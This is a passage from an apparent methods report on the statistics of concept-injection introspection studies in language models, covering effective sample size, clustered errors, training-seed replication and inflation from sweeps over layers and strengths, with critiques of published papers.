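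Few papers report r, but the results of Macar and colleagues allow a rough estimate. They split their 500 concepts at a detection rate of 32%. The 242 concepts above the line averaged 66.1% and the 258 below it averaged 8.8%, which gives an overall average of 36.5%. The variance between the two groups is

0.484 × 0.516 × (0.661 − 0.088)² = 0.082

The total variance is 0.365 × 0.635 = 0.232, so r is roughly 0.35.

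This estimate of r has two biases. Splitting concepts by their observed rates puts lucky concepts in the upper group and unlucky ones in the lower, which exaggerates the gap between the groups. With 100 trials per concept, this adds less than 0.01 to r. The other bias is larger and makes r too low, because the calculation ignores variation within each group. Allowing for the 63 concepts that Gemma never detected and the 55 it detected at least 90% of the time raises r to at least 0.39. Macar and colleagues give the difference between the hit rate and the false-positive rate as 38.2 ± 1.5 points. If that margin is a standard error across concepts, r is about 0.47.

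The differences between concepts are also fairly stable. Macar and colleagues varied the trial number in the prompt from 1 to 10, and the concept rankings under different trial numbers correlated at 0.88 on average.

These figures describe detection in one model at one layer, strength and prompt. A researcher planning a study could assume an r between 0.35 and 0.5, then estimate it from the study's own data. For equal numbers of trials, the steps are:

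1. Compute the detection rate of each concept and the variance of these rates.
2. For each concept, compute rate × (1 − rate) / (m − 1), and average the results. This is the part of the variance that comes from sampling answers.
3. Subtract the second number from the first and divide by p(1 − p).

The estimate requires at least two trials per concept, and it is unreliable with only ten or so concepts.

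### The number of concepts for a given precision

With k concepts and m trials on each, the approximate half-width of the 95% interval is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) × [ r + (1 − r)/m ] / k )

More trials shrink only the term (1 − r)/m. Reducing the effect of r requires more concepts. The table shows roughly how many concepts a study needs for a margin of ±5 points at an average detection rate of 36.5%.

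| Trials per concept | Concepts at r = 0.35 | Total trials | Concepts at r = 0.47 | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 356 | 356 | 356 |
| 2 | 240 | 480 | 262 | 524 |
| 5 | 171 | 855 | 205 | 1,025 |
| 10 | 148 | 1,480 | 186 | 1,860 |
| 100 | 127 | 12,700 | 169 | 16,900 |
| Unlimited | 125 | – | 167 | – |

A margin of ±10 points requires only a quarter as many concepts. At r = 0.35, that is about 89 concepts with one trial each, 37 with ten trials each, or 31 with unlimited trials. A study with nine concepts falls far short of both targets. Even with unlimited trials, its margin is about ±22 points after correcting for the small number of concepts.

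A fixed number of trials therefore gives a more precise estimate when it covers more concepts with fewer repeats of each. At r = 0.35, 500 trials give a margin of ±4.2 points if they cover 500 concepts, ±8.6 points if they cover 50, and at least ±18 points if they cover ten.

Repeats make more sense when a new concept is expensive. If adding a concept costs C times as much as running one trial, the most efficient number of trials per concept is

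m = √( C × (1 − r) / r )

At r = 0.35, this gives 1.4 trials per concept if adding a concept takes as much work as running a trial, 4.3 if it takes ten times as much, and 9.6 if it takes fifty times as much. Lindsey's method needs only one short prompt per word once the baseline average exists, so one or two trials per concept are about right. More trials per concept make sense if each vector requires forty handwritten sentences.

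The best way to split trials between concepts and repeats also depends on the question. One trial per concept gives the most precise average for a given number of trials, but it doesn't show which concepts the model can detect. Macar and colleagues wanted to explain why detection succeeds for some concepts and fails for others, so they needed an accurate rate for each one. They ran 100 trials per concept, which would be wasteful if the average were the only goal.

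*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a related rule for language model evaluations. Collecting more answers to each question stops being useful once the sampling variance divided by the number of answers is much smaller than the variance between questions. In the paper's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which corresponds to r = 1/3, close to the lower estimate for Gemma. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of the average by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

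Miller also recommends reading the model's probability for each answer, where the task allows it, instead of sampling. For a yes-or-no question about injection, the probability of "yes" in a single run equals the rate of "yes" answers that unlimited sampling would give. Even then, a study needs about 125 concepts for a precision of ±5 points, as the last row of the table shows.

Setting the temperature to 0 also removes the sampling noise, but Miller advises against it. A concept with a 60% chance of "yes" would then always get a "yes", and one with a 40% chance would always get a "no". In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, this triples the variance between questions. In a concept injection study, r would rise to 1.

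### Computing the interval

The formulas above help with planning. Once the data exist, a researcher can calculate the interval without estimating r. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent, and uses clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. With concepts as the clusters, the calculation first adds up how far each concept's trials deviate from the overall average, and then squares and sums these totals:

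clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over concepts ( Σ over trials (s − s̄) )² )

Here n is the total number of trials, s is the score of one trial (1 for a detection, 0 otherwise) and s̄ is the average score. If trials of the same concept tend to agree, their deviations from s̄ add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. If every concept has the same number of trials, a shortcut is to compute the detection rate for each concept, then divide the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of concepts.

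When Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic's models on existing tests, the clustered one was about two to three times as large as the ordinary one. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. On MGSM, which asks 250 maths problems in several languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86. The MGSM figures imply an r of about 0.28, so versions of one maths problem resemble each other somewhat less than trials of one concept do in Gemma. For the 50,000 trials of Macar and colleagues, the ordinary standard error would be 0.2 points and the clustered one between 1.3 and 1.5.

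**The bootstrap over concepts** reaches the same goal by simulation. For 500 concepts, a program draws 500 from the list at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the trials of each concept it draws. It computes the average detection rate, repeats the procedure 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing single trials instead of whole concepts would repeat the original mistake. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library whose `cluster_ci` function does this bootstrap. The bootstrap is convenient for quantities without a simple formula, such as the share of detections that also name the right concept.

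Both methods give intervals that are too narrow when there are few concepts. With nine, the simple bootstrap interval is about 20% too short. It is better to take one rate per concept and use the t distribution, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.31 for nine concepts. Both methods also fail if the model never detects anything, because they return an interval of zero width. A cautious researcher can use the exact interval with the number of concepts in place of the number of trials. For 50 concepts without a single detection, its upper limit is 7.1%, however many trials each concept had.

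**A logistic model with concept effects.** The third option is to model the detection rate p_j of each concept j:

log( p_j / (1 − p_j) ) = b + u_j

The number b is the same for all concepts, and u_j is concept j's deviation, which is assumed to follow a bell curve. The model handles unequal numbers of trials, and it can include properties of the word, such as how concrete it is, and separate effects for the prompt or the vector.

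The logistic model has two drawbacks here. When converted back into a rate, b describes the median concept rather than the average over concepts. Gemma's median detection rate was 30.0%, while its average was 38.2%. The bell curve also fits poorly because the rates cluster near 0% and above 90%. For estimating a single average, using one rate per concept is simpler and requires fewer assumptions. The logistic model is more useful for studying what makes a concept detectable.

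### The unit in published analyses

A reader judging a published interval or p-value can ask which unit the researchers counted. The table applies the design effect to three designs. It uses Gemma's r for all three, which is a guess for the other models.

| Design | Concepts | Trials per concept | Total trials | Effective sample at r = 0.35 | At r = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues, main experiment | 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 1,403 | 1,052 |
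| Singh and colleagues, injection trials | 32 | 250 | 8,000 | 91 | 68 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, one layer and strength in Qwen | 821 | 1 | 821 | 821 | 821 |

Lederman and Mahowald's study has the most useful design for estimating an average over concepts. They ran each of their 821 words once at every combination of layer and strength. The Wilson intervals in their breakdown by strength therefore use one trial per concept and need no correction for repeats, though they are calculated only from answers that stayed coherent.

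To test whether detection rates are above zero, they fitted regressions with one data point per layer, which gives 15 points for Qwen and 8 for Llama. The layers are not independent samples, because every layer received the same 821 concepts in the same model. Testing every second layer instead of every fifth would make the result more significant without adding any concepts or models. However, the conclusion that Qwen often reports an injection does not depend on this test. Its detection rate at layer 30 was 53.9%. If all answers were coherent, 821 concepts would give that rate a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, even if the five trials of each concept were perfectly correlated.

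The error bars in *Latent Introspection* show one standard deviation over all 90 pairs of seed and concept. They show how widely the results vary, which is informative because the nine concepts are so different. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 90 to get a standard error would treat the nine concepts as if there were 90.

Most of the error bars in Macar and colleagues' paper show 95% confidence intervals, and for some experiments the paper specifies that these are computed across the 500 concepts. One experiment used 100 randomly selected concepts with ten trials each, which provide as much information as 191 to 241 independent trials. Some features promote the answer "no" in the unsteered model, so one would expect switching them off to affect detection. Restoring them to their uninjected values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%, a drop far larger than the margin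 of error of 6 or 7 points.

Running more trials on a short list of concepts can make a result as significant as researchers like, but only for a claim about those concepts. Suppose a localisation test has ten concepts, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The model locates two of the concepts 35% of the time and guesses on the other eight, so its average accuracy is 15%. With 1,000 trials the p-value is below 0.00001, and the model does beat guessing on this list. But a t-test on the ten accuracies gives p = 0.17, and more trials would not lower it, so the data can't show that average accuracy over new concepts is above chance.

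### Choosing the concepts

A larger sample does not help if it comes from the wrong population, because the average detection rate depends on the mix of words. About half of the 500 concepts Macar and colleagues used were in the easily detected group. If only a quarter had been, with the same average for each group, the overall detection rate would have been 23% instead of 37%.

Published word lists differ in how they were chosen. Lindsey describes his 50 words as randomly selected, but they include "dirigibles", "kaleidoscopes", "masquerades" and "xylophones". Lederman and Mahowald added 771 common English nouns, such as "access", "percent" and "staff", chosen to cover a range of frequency and concreteness. Macar and colleagues added 450 words from 20 categories to Lindsey's 50. Researchers can make clear what their words represent by naming a source, such as the 5,000 most frequent English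 nouns, and drawing from it at random. If some kinds of word matter more than others, they can draw separately within each kind and report how many words came from each.

Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns and Gemma on concrete, vivid words, but both patterns had exceptions. Lindsey found a success rate above zero in every category, and the words that Gemma never detected included everyday objects such as "pillows" and "silk" as well as abstract words such as "irony" and "karma". In Lederman and Mahowald's study, the ten words that Qwen3-235B detected most often included "effect", "statement", "situation" and "title". None of those ten was in the top ten for Llama 3.1 405B, which included "forest", "genius" and "coincidence". Two unrelated rankings of 821 words would usually share no top-ten word, so this comparison gives no sign that the same words are easy for both models to detect.

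Comparing categories takes many more concepts than estimating one average. Splitting 500 concepts into 20 categories leaves about 25 in each, with a margin of error between ±12 and ±14 points per category. A researcher running one trial per concept needs about 120 concepts per category to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 15%. Claims that models detect abstract or concrete words best should therefore come with the number of words per category.

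Pearson-Vogel and colleagues chose nine concepts by hand to cover concrete objects, abstract notions and emotions. They injected one concept, showed the model a numbered list and read the probability it gave to each number. With the prompt that gave the best results, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". With another prompt, whose results are shown in the table, the figure for "death" fell to 6%. The table's last column can be calculated from the other two, because each concept was injected equally often.

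| Injected concept | Identified when injected | Share of all guesses | Guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 89% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 73% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 38% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 33% |
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 26% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 23% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 21% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 6% |

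"Programming" has the highest identification rate largely because the model often guessed it regardless of which concept was injected. When the model guessed "love", however, it was usually right. A study would have reported almost perfect identification if it had tested only "programming" and "truth", and none if it had tested only "cats" and "bread".

On average, the model gave a concept 18.5 percentage points more probability when that concept was injected than it did overall. If the nine concepts are treated as a sample, the 95% interval for this advantage runs from about −2 to 39 points. The results are good evidence that the model carries information about which of these nine concepts was injected, but weak evidence about concepts in general. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues caution that their nine hand-picked concepts are not a systematic sample.

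A model that often guesses the same word can seem better at identifying concepts than it is. Qwen3-235B said "apple" in 3,542 of the 4,733 cases (74.8%) where it claimed a detection but named the wrong concept. Llama did so in 21.3% of such cases, and "dog" was also among the top three wrong guesses in both models. If a short list contained "apple", Qwen would often name it correctly by default. The 821 words include neither "apple" nor "dog", but they do include "fruit", "banana", "cherry", "lemon" and "puppy". A grader that accepts related words could count a default guess as correct for any of these.

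A simple check is to shuffle the injected concepts among the answers and grade them again. The success rate after shuffling shows how often the model's usual guesses would match by chance. Only the excess over that rate is evidence of identification. The check requires more grading but no new trials.

The 821 words also include near-synonyms and plurals, such as "phone", "phones" and "telephone", "camera" and "cameras", "memory" and "memories", and "lawyer" and "attorney". Such words probably have similar vectors, and similar vectors tend to have similar detection rates. In Gemma, a linear model predicted 44% of the variance in detection rates from the concept vectors alone.

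Concept vectors often overlap substantially, even when the list of concepts covers many categories. Macar and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between pairs of their vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.28. For random directions in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's, the standard deviation would be about 0.014. A list of 500 words therefore provides fewer than 500 independent concepts. A researcher can account for this by grouping closely related concepts and treating each group as a cluster in the bootstrap.

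The extraction method can give all the vectors a common component. For example, if every vector is the difference between a specific word and a general one, such as "dog" minus "animal", a model may respond to specificity rather than to the concept of a dog. Adding more pairs of the same form would not reveal this, so some of the concepts need vectors computed in a different way.

Researchers sometimes keep only the concepts that worked in an earlier run. This was sensible in Lederman and Mahowald's check for a bias towards "yes", because a bias would be most likely to show with the concepts that each model detected most often. But a detection rate measured on selected concepts applies only to those concepts. The rate also needs to be measured on new trials, because some concepts will have been selected by luck.

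**Held-out concepts.** A model trained to report injections of particular words may learn only those words, so it also needs to be tested on concepts left out of training. Macar and colleagues trained one additional vector on 400 concepts to make Gemma report injections more readily, then tested it on 100 others. At the best layer, the detection rate on the held-out concepts rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the share of trials in which the model both detected and correctly identified the concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false positives. With 100 concepts, the margin of error on an average rate is about 6 points, so sampling error can't explain these gains.

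Held-out words test generalisation only as far as they differ from the training words. If "phone" is in the training set and "telephone" is in the test set, the model may succeed on "telephone" because it was trained on "phone". A stricter test holds out whole families or categories, for example by training on 16 of 20 categories and testing on the other four. The number of held-out categories then limits what the study can show about new kinds of concept, even if each category contains 25 words.

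## How many seeds, and seeds of what

Held-out concepts show whether a trained model can report injections of words it didn't see in training, but not whether a second training run with the same data and settings would produce a model that can do the same. Papers often address this by giving a number of seeds, but each kind of seed supports a different generalisation. Intervals and tests without a named source are again this report's calculations, and they treat training runs as independent.

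### Four kinds of seed

| Seed for | What a new seed changes | What the results then generalise to |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The answer to the same prompt under the same vector | Other answers from this network |
| Vector extraction | The baseline words or example sentences behind a concept vector | Other vectors that the same method gives for the same word |
| Fine-tuning | The starting values of the trained weights and the order of the examples | Other networks that the same recipe produces from the same starting model |
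| Pretraining | The initial weights of the whole network and the order of its training text | Other models with the same architecture and training data |

A new sampling seed changes nothing at temperature 0 or when researchers read the scores directly.

An extraction seed likewise matters only if extraction has a random step. Lindsey's method has none, since it uses one prompt per word and a fixed list of baseline words. Changing the seed also can't show whether a result holds for vectors extracted by a different method. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to report injections, then tested it on vectors from several methods, all scaled to the same length. The model detected 89% of vectors from the method used in training and 96% of vectors computed from clusters of activations, but only 1% of vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction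 along which activations vary most.

Most studies that train models to introspect use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. The fine-tuning seed determines the adapter's starting values and the order of the training examples. A newly trained network also needs new concept vectors, because the old ones describe the old network's activations. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman recalculated their training vectors every 50 steps for this reason in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. If a researcher repeats the whole procedure, the spread between runs therefore includes variation from the new vectors and new answers as well as from the seed.

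Very few introspection studies can vary the pretraining seed, because developers usually release one network per model. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is a single sample from the networks that Meta's training procedure could have produced.

### Why more answers can't replace a second run

For R training runs with T trials each, the uncertainty of the average has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between runs) / R + (variance of a trial within a run) / (R × T)

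More trials shrink only the second part. Suppose a recipe produces models with an average detection rate of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs.

| Training runs | Trials per run | Total trials | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.0 |

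With one run, collecting a hundred times as many answers reduces the error by less than a point. Adding a second run reduces it by more than two and a half points, even with the same 100 answers in total. The effective sample size problem therefore applies to runs as well as concepts.

A researcher with one run would also underestimate the error, because data from one run can't show how much runs differ. The usual formula gives an error of about 4 points for 100 trials and 0.4 for 10,000, and the second figure would be 25 times too small.

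### Intervals from a few runs

When a study has several runs, the simplest analysis takes one score per run and computes a t interval:

average ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the n scores. The multiplier t is larger than 1.96 because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Runs | Multiplier t | Half-width of the 95% interval, in units of s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 |
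| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval. Going from ten to twenty cuts it by only about a third.

Suppose three runs reach detection rates of 70%, 80% and 90%. Their average is 80% and s is 10 points, so the interval is 80 ± 24.8, or from 55% to 105%. No detection rate can exceed 100%, but cutting the interval off there would not make the lower end more trustworthy. A researcher can avoid impossible values by converting the rates to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), computing the interval on that scale and converting back, which gives 45% to 96%. With either method, three runs are too few to tell whether the recipe typically produces a model that detects half of the injections or nearly all of them.

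The bootstrap doesn't help here. Of the 27 equally likely resamples, one consists of the 70% run three times and another of the 90% run three times. Each makes up 3.7% of resamples, more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end, so the interval is exactly 70% to 90%, the range of the three runs.

Someone who plans to use the recipe once may care more about the next run than about the average. The 95% prediction interval for one more run is the average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n). With three runs, the interval extends five standard deviations on either side of the average, which here covers almost every possible rate. With five runs, it extends three standard deviations on either side.

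The t interval assumes that scores from different runs roughly follow a bell curve. A researcher who doubts this can use a sign test, which counts only how many runs improved on the untrained model. If training had no effect, each run would be equally likely to score higher or lower, and the two-sided probability that all n runs agree would be

p = 2 × (1/2)^n

Five runs that all agree give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six runs. If one run disagrees, it requires nine in total.

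The same arithmetic applies when the units are models. Rivera and Africa also tested whether a model that can detect a vector is better at resisting it. They injected vectors that push towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question, and all five models gave that answer more often after detection training, by 4 to 25 points. Five increases out of five narrowly miss significance on a sign test, although the test ignores their size.

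A recipe can also fail completely in some runs, which neither the average nor the sign test describes well. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed 51% of the time. After n successes and no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same formula as for clean control trials. The bound is 95% after one run, 63% after three, 26% after ten and 14% after twenty.

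### What an error bar shows

The quantities that error bars can show differ greatly when there are few runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, the bars extend this far on each side:

| Runs | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 5.8 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The standard error and the 95% confidence interval shrink as runs accumulate, but the standard deviation does not. With three runs, a bar showing the standard error is less than a quarter as long as one showing the 95% interval. Rubin and colleagues use bars that show one standard deviation across three data seeds, and 95% confidence intervals would be about two and a half times as long.

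Readers often compare two conditions by checking whether their error bars overlap. Suppose each condition has three runs and the same spread. If the standard error bars just touch, a t-test gives p = 0.23, which is no evidence of a difference. If the 95% confidence intervals just touch, it gives p = 0.004. Bars that look the same can therefore support opposite conclusions, so the caption has to state what the bars show and what they were computed across, such as "standard deviation across five fine-tuning seeds" rather than "± over seeds".

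### The training runs behind published results

In the first version of their paper, Rivera and Africa studied one model with 7 billion parameters. Before training, the model succeeded on 1 of 240 trials. After training on 40 concepts, it succeeded on 17 of 20 held-out concepts (85%) at the best injection strength, and on 70% of trials across all four strengths. The paper mentions no seeds and no repeat of the training. The Wilson interval for 17 out of 20 is 64% to 95%. The interval applies to new concepts for this one trained model at one strength, and assumes the strength was fixed in advance.

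Rivera and Africa later expanded the study to seven models, 500 training concepts and 121 held-out ones, and trained each model with five seeds. Each seed changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data. The plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations across the five runs, so multiplying them by 1.24 gives confidence intervals.

| Model | Detection rate before training | After training, average ± standard deviation | 95% t interval for the average |
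|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% ± 1.0 | 94.3% to 96.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% ± 0.4 | 90.3% to 91.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% ± 1.6 | 83.5% to 87.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% ± 1.0 | 48.8% to 51.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% ± 0.6 | 42.6% to 44.0% |

These results are much better evidence that the recipe works than the original 17 out of 20. They also show that the choice of model matters far more than the seed, since the two 7B models differ by more than 35 points.

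The narrow intervals account only for variation between fine-tuning seeds. All five runs used the same 121 test concepts. For a new set of concepts, the margin for Qwen 2.5 32B would be between about ±1.8 and ±3.7 points, depending on how strongly trials of the same concept agree. Changes in the set-up seem to matter even more. Llama 3 8B detected an average of 43.3% of injections in the main experiment, but 88% at about the same depth in a separate comparison of injection layers. Gemma 2 9B had no false positives in the main experiment, but a rate of 5% in a comparison of token positions. The tests may have used different strengths or adapters. The standard deviation of half a point between seeds does not measure differences of this kind.

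*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports one result for each of 18 adapters, which cover six training conditions in each of three Llama models. It gives no error bars and mentions no repeat runs. In the best condition, the 1B model learned to locate concept vectors injected at randomly chosen layers, and its average localisation accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. The 60.6% comes from the best of three epochs (passes through the training data), which inflates it somewhat.

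The gain is too large to dismiss, but one run per condition is not enough for finer comparisons. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation 1.41 times that between runs of one recipe, so it must exceed about 2.8 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant. The 1B model scored 14.9% when it was trained on random vectors instead, and that 45.7-point gap would be significant unless the standard deviation between runs was more than 16 points. Another condition, which also trained the model to name the concept, scored 55.5%. This 5.1-point gap would be significant only if the standard deviation were below 1.8 points, and Hahami and colleagues did not measure it.

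All six adapters for the 1B model beat the untrained model, which is just enough for a significant sign test. But each used a different training recipe, and each score comes from the adapter's best epoch. The 8B model's results are another reason to repeat runs. Three of its six adapters score exactly 10.0% on both the localisation test and a two-option test, where guessing gives 50%. For one of the three, the main results table instead lists the untrained model's scores. The training may have collapsed, or the table may contain an error. With one run per condition, a reader cannot tell whether those conditions are bad for training or these particular runs failed.

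*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses fine-tuning runs to help explain where the ability comes from. Macar and colleagues started from an OLMo 3.1 32B model that had learned only to imitate good answers, and used different methods to train adapters on the same 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer over the worse one, the hit rate was 14.4 ± 1.6 points above the false-positive rate. With further imitation of the better answers, it was 13.5 ± 3.6 points below.

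These plus-or-minus figures almost certainly measure how much results would vary if the same adapter gave new answers, not how much they vary between training runs. The figures also appear beside OLMo's official checkpoints, each of which is a single network. For the rate of detecting and correctly naming a concept, the figures for eight of the nine adapters match the standard error of a proportion in 500 independent trials. For example, 6.8 ± 1.1% matches √(0.068 × 0.932 / 500) = 0.011. Each training condition therefore appears to rest on one run.

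The main conclusion, that models need to learn from contrasts between answers, has more support than this suggests. Macar and colleagues also trained eight adapters with DPO, each without one type of data, such as code or maths, so these runs are nearly repeats of each other. All eight had a higher hit rate than false-positive rate. The differences ranged from 8.3 to 14.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which sampling the answers alone could produce. Eight more adapters, each trained on a single type of data, also had positive differences. If imitation training varies about as little between runs, chance cannot explain the 28-point gap between it and DPO.

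Thompson and colleagues trained two adapters on Gemma 3 27B, one to detect injections and one to detect and name them. They trained on 300 nouns and tested on 50 others. The trained model reached 100% accuracy at detection and 84% at identification. Their main conclusion is that detection training transferred little to identification, and that neither kind of training transferred much to tasks such as controlling how strongly the model represents a concept. One adapter can show that training succeeds, but it is weaker evidence that training fails to transfer, because training might have transferred in another run. Thompson and colleagues report that models trained at other injection strengths did equally well at detecting and naming concepts. This informally replicates the finding that training succeeds, but not the finding that it transfers little.

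Plunkett and colleagues' study of decision weights in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini uses 100 invented agents with five weights each. But the agents all belong to the same fine-tuned model, so they don't count as 100 training runs. The study reports one correlation per model at each stage, so its intervals describe how well those particular models report their weights.

| Study | Models trained | Runs reported per condition | What the published error covers |
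|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and Africa, first version | 1 | 1 | None given for new runs |
| Rivera and Africa, later version | 7 | 5 | Standard deviation between fine-tuning runs |
| Hahami and colleagues | 3 | 1 | None given |
| Macar and colleagues, OLMo comparisons | 1 | 1 | Apparently new answers only |
| Thompson and colleagues | 1 | 1 | None given for new runs |
| Plunkett and colleagues | 2 | 1 | Agents and choices within each trained model |

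### How much seeds matter elsewhere

Work outside introspection suggests that the number of seeds needed depends on the kind of seed and on the test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) measured the effect of sampling seeds on maths benchmarks and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. This is partly because the benchmarks are small. AIME 2024, for example, has only 30 questions, so a single question moves the score by 3.3 points. All of this variation occurred with each model's weights fixed, and averaging over more answers removes it.

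Changing the fine-tuning seed can have a large effect that the usual test does not reveal. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On a harder kind of question, which asked whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. BERT is small and old by current standards, but introspection training could have the same problem. Rivera and Africa's five runs agreed closely on held-out words with the same kind of vector. Separate repeats are needed to test whether they would agree as closely on vectors from a new method, or on a task far from the training task.

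*PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) varied the pretraining seed, training nine new networks at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and comparing them with the original Pythia networks. Training was mostly consistent across seeds, though some runs were outliers. These networks would suit a test of whether introspection depends on the pretraining seed, but they are probably too small to introspect without fine-tuning. Even Llama 1B was at or below chance before Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned it. Researchers could apply the same fine-tuning to the ten 410-million-parameter networks, if it works at that size.

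### When retraining costs too much

The cost objection is convincing for pretraining, because training a second 32-billion-parameter model from scratch is too expensive to justify just to narrow a confidence interval in an introspection paper. It is also convincing for commercial models, which outside researchers can't retrain.

Compute is a much weaker reason to skip repeat runs when training adapters. Rivera and Africa needed about four hours on one A100 GPU to train each model and one more to evaluate it, so going from one run to five adds a little over 20 GPU-hours per model. Hahami and colleagues train for only 375 updates. A team that can train 18 adapters could drop some conditions and repeat the most important ones. Two conditions with six runs each take 12 adapters, and six runs is also the minimum for the sign test.

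If even that takes too much compute, a researcher can use an estimate of the variation from other models. Pooling Rivera and Africa's seven models gives a standard deviation between runs of 1.2 points. If that figure also held for an eighth model trained in the same way, a single run would estimate the recipe's average to within about ±2.5 points. This is a strong assumption, because the seven models' own standard deviations ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points, and the pooled figure does not carry over to other recipes. Using it is still better than treating the variation as zero.

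Many claims don't need a second training run. For a claim about one deployed model, more concepts and control trials help more than retraining would. One run is also enough to show that a training result is possible. The rise from 1 success in 240 trials to 17 in 20 shows that fine-tuning can produce a 7B model that reports injections of words it was not trained on. It does not show that the recipe usually works, that 85% is its typical result, or that it beats another recipe with a slightly lower score. A paper with one run can say "we trained a model that detects injections" instead of "training makes models detect injections", and state that the interval covers new answers or concepts but not new training runs.

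## Prompts, layers and strengths: separating the search from the test

Researchers first have to choose which layer to inject the vector into, how strongly to inject it, and how to word the question. Most run a sweep, trying many combinations of layer, strength and sometimes prompt, and report the one with the highest detection rate. That rate tends to exceed the true rate at the same setting, because choosing the highest result favours luck as well as good settings. Numbers without a named source are again this report's calculations.

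### The best of many results

Suppose a model detects 10% of injections at every setting. A researcher tests 50 concepts once each at 40 settings, and the results are independent. Each observed rate has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so some settings land above 10% and some below. On average, the highest of them is

expected best rate ≈ true rate + c × standard error

where c is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve. For 40 draws c is 2.16, which gives 19%. The exact binomial calculation gives 20%, because counts near zero have more room to stray upwards than downwards. In 63% of such sweeps, at least one setting shows ten or more successes in 50, although no setting is better than any other.

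| Settings tried | Expected best rate, 50 trials each | Expected best rate, 500 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 17% | 12.1% |
| 40 | 20% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 22% | 13.5% |

The excess in the best observed rate grows slowly with the number of settings and shrinks much faster with the number of trials at each. It also depends on how much the settings' true rates differ. If one setting has a true rate of 30% and the other 39 have 10%, the best observed rate is less than half a percentage point too high on average, because the same setting nearly always wins. The best rate is therefore inflated mainly when it narrowly leads many similar rates.

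Settings in a real sweep are rarely independent. Researchers often inject the same concepts at every setting, and neighbouring layers behave alike. If the results at any two settings correlate at ρ, the formula becomes

expected best rate ≈ true rate + c × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

Luck that all settings share raises or lowers their rates together, so it doesn't affect which setting scores best. In the example, the expected best rate falls from 19% to 16.5% at ρ = 0.5 and to 13% at ρ = 0.9. But if the 50 concepts happen to be easy, they may be easy at every setting and inflate every rate, and only testing new concepts would reveal this.

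Researchers can also select the strength separately for each concept, since Lindsey notes that the strength at which a model succeeds varies by concept. Suppose a concept counts as detected if the model reports it at any of four strengths. If the true detection rate is 10% at each strength and the answers are independent, 34% of concepts would be expected to count as detected. For a fair comparison, control trials would need the same four chances to produce a false positive.

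### Settings chosen and tested in published sweeps

Lindsey drew new words for each combination of layer and strength, so one lucky draw could not raise the success rate at every setting, as it could with a fixed list. His best result for Opus 4.1 was about ten successes in 50, which is what the example above produces from a true rate of 10%. The search probably inflated his result by less than in the example, because the success rate peaked clearly at one layer instead of being flat. Raising the multiplier in the Wilson formula from 1.96 to 3.23 allows for a search over 40 settings. The effect survives this correction, but the interval widens from 11–33% to 8–43%.

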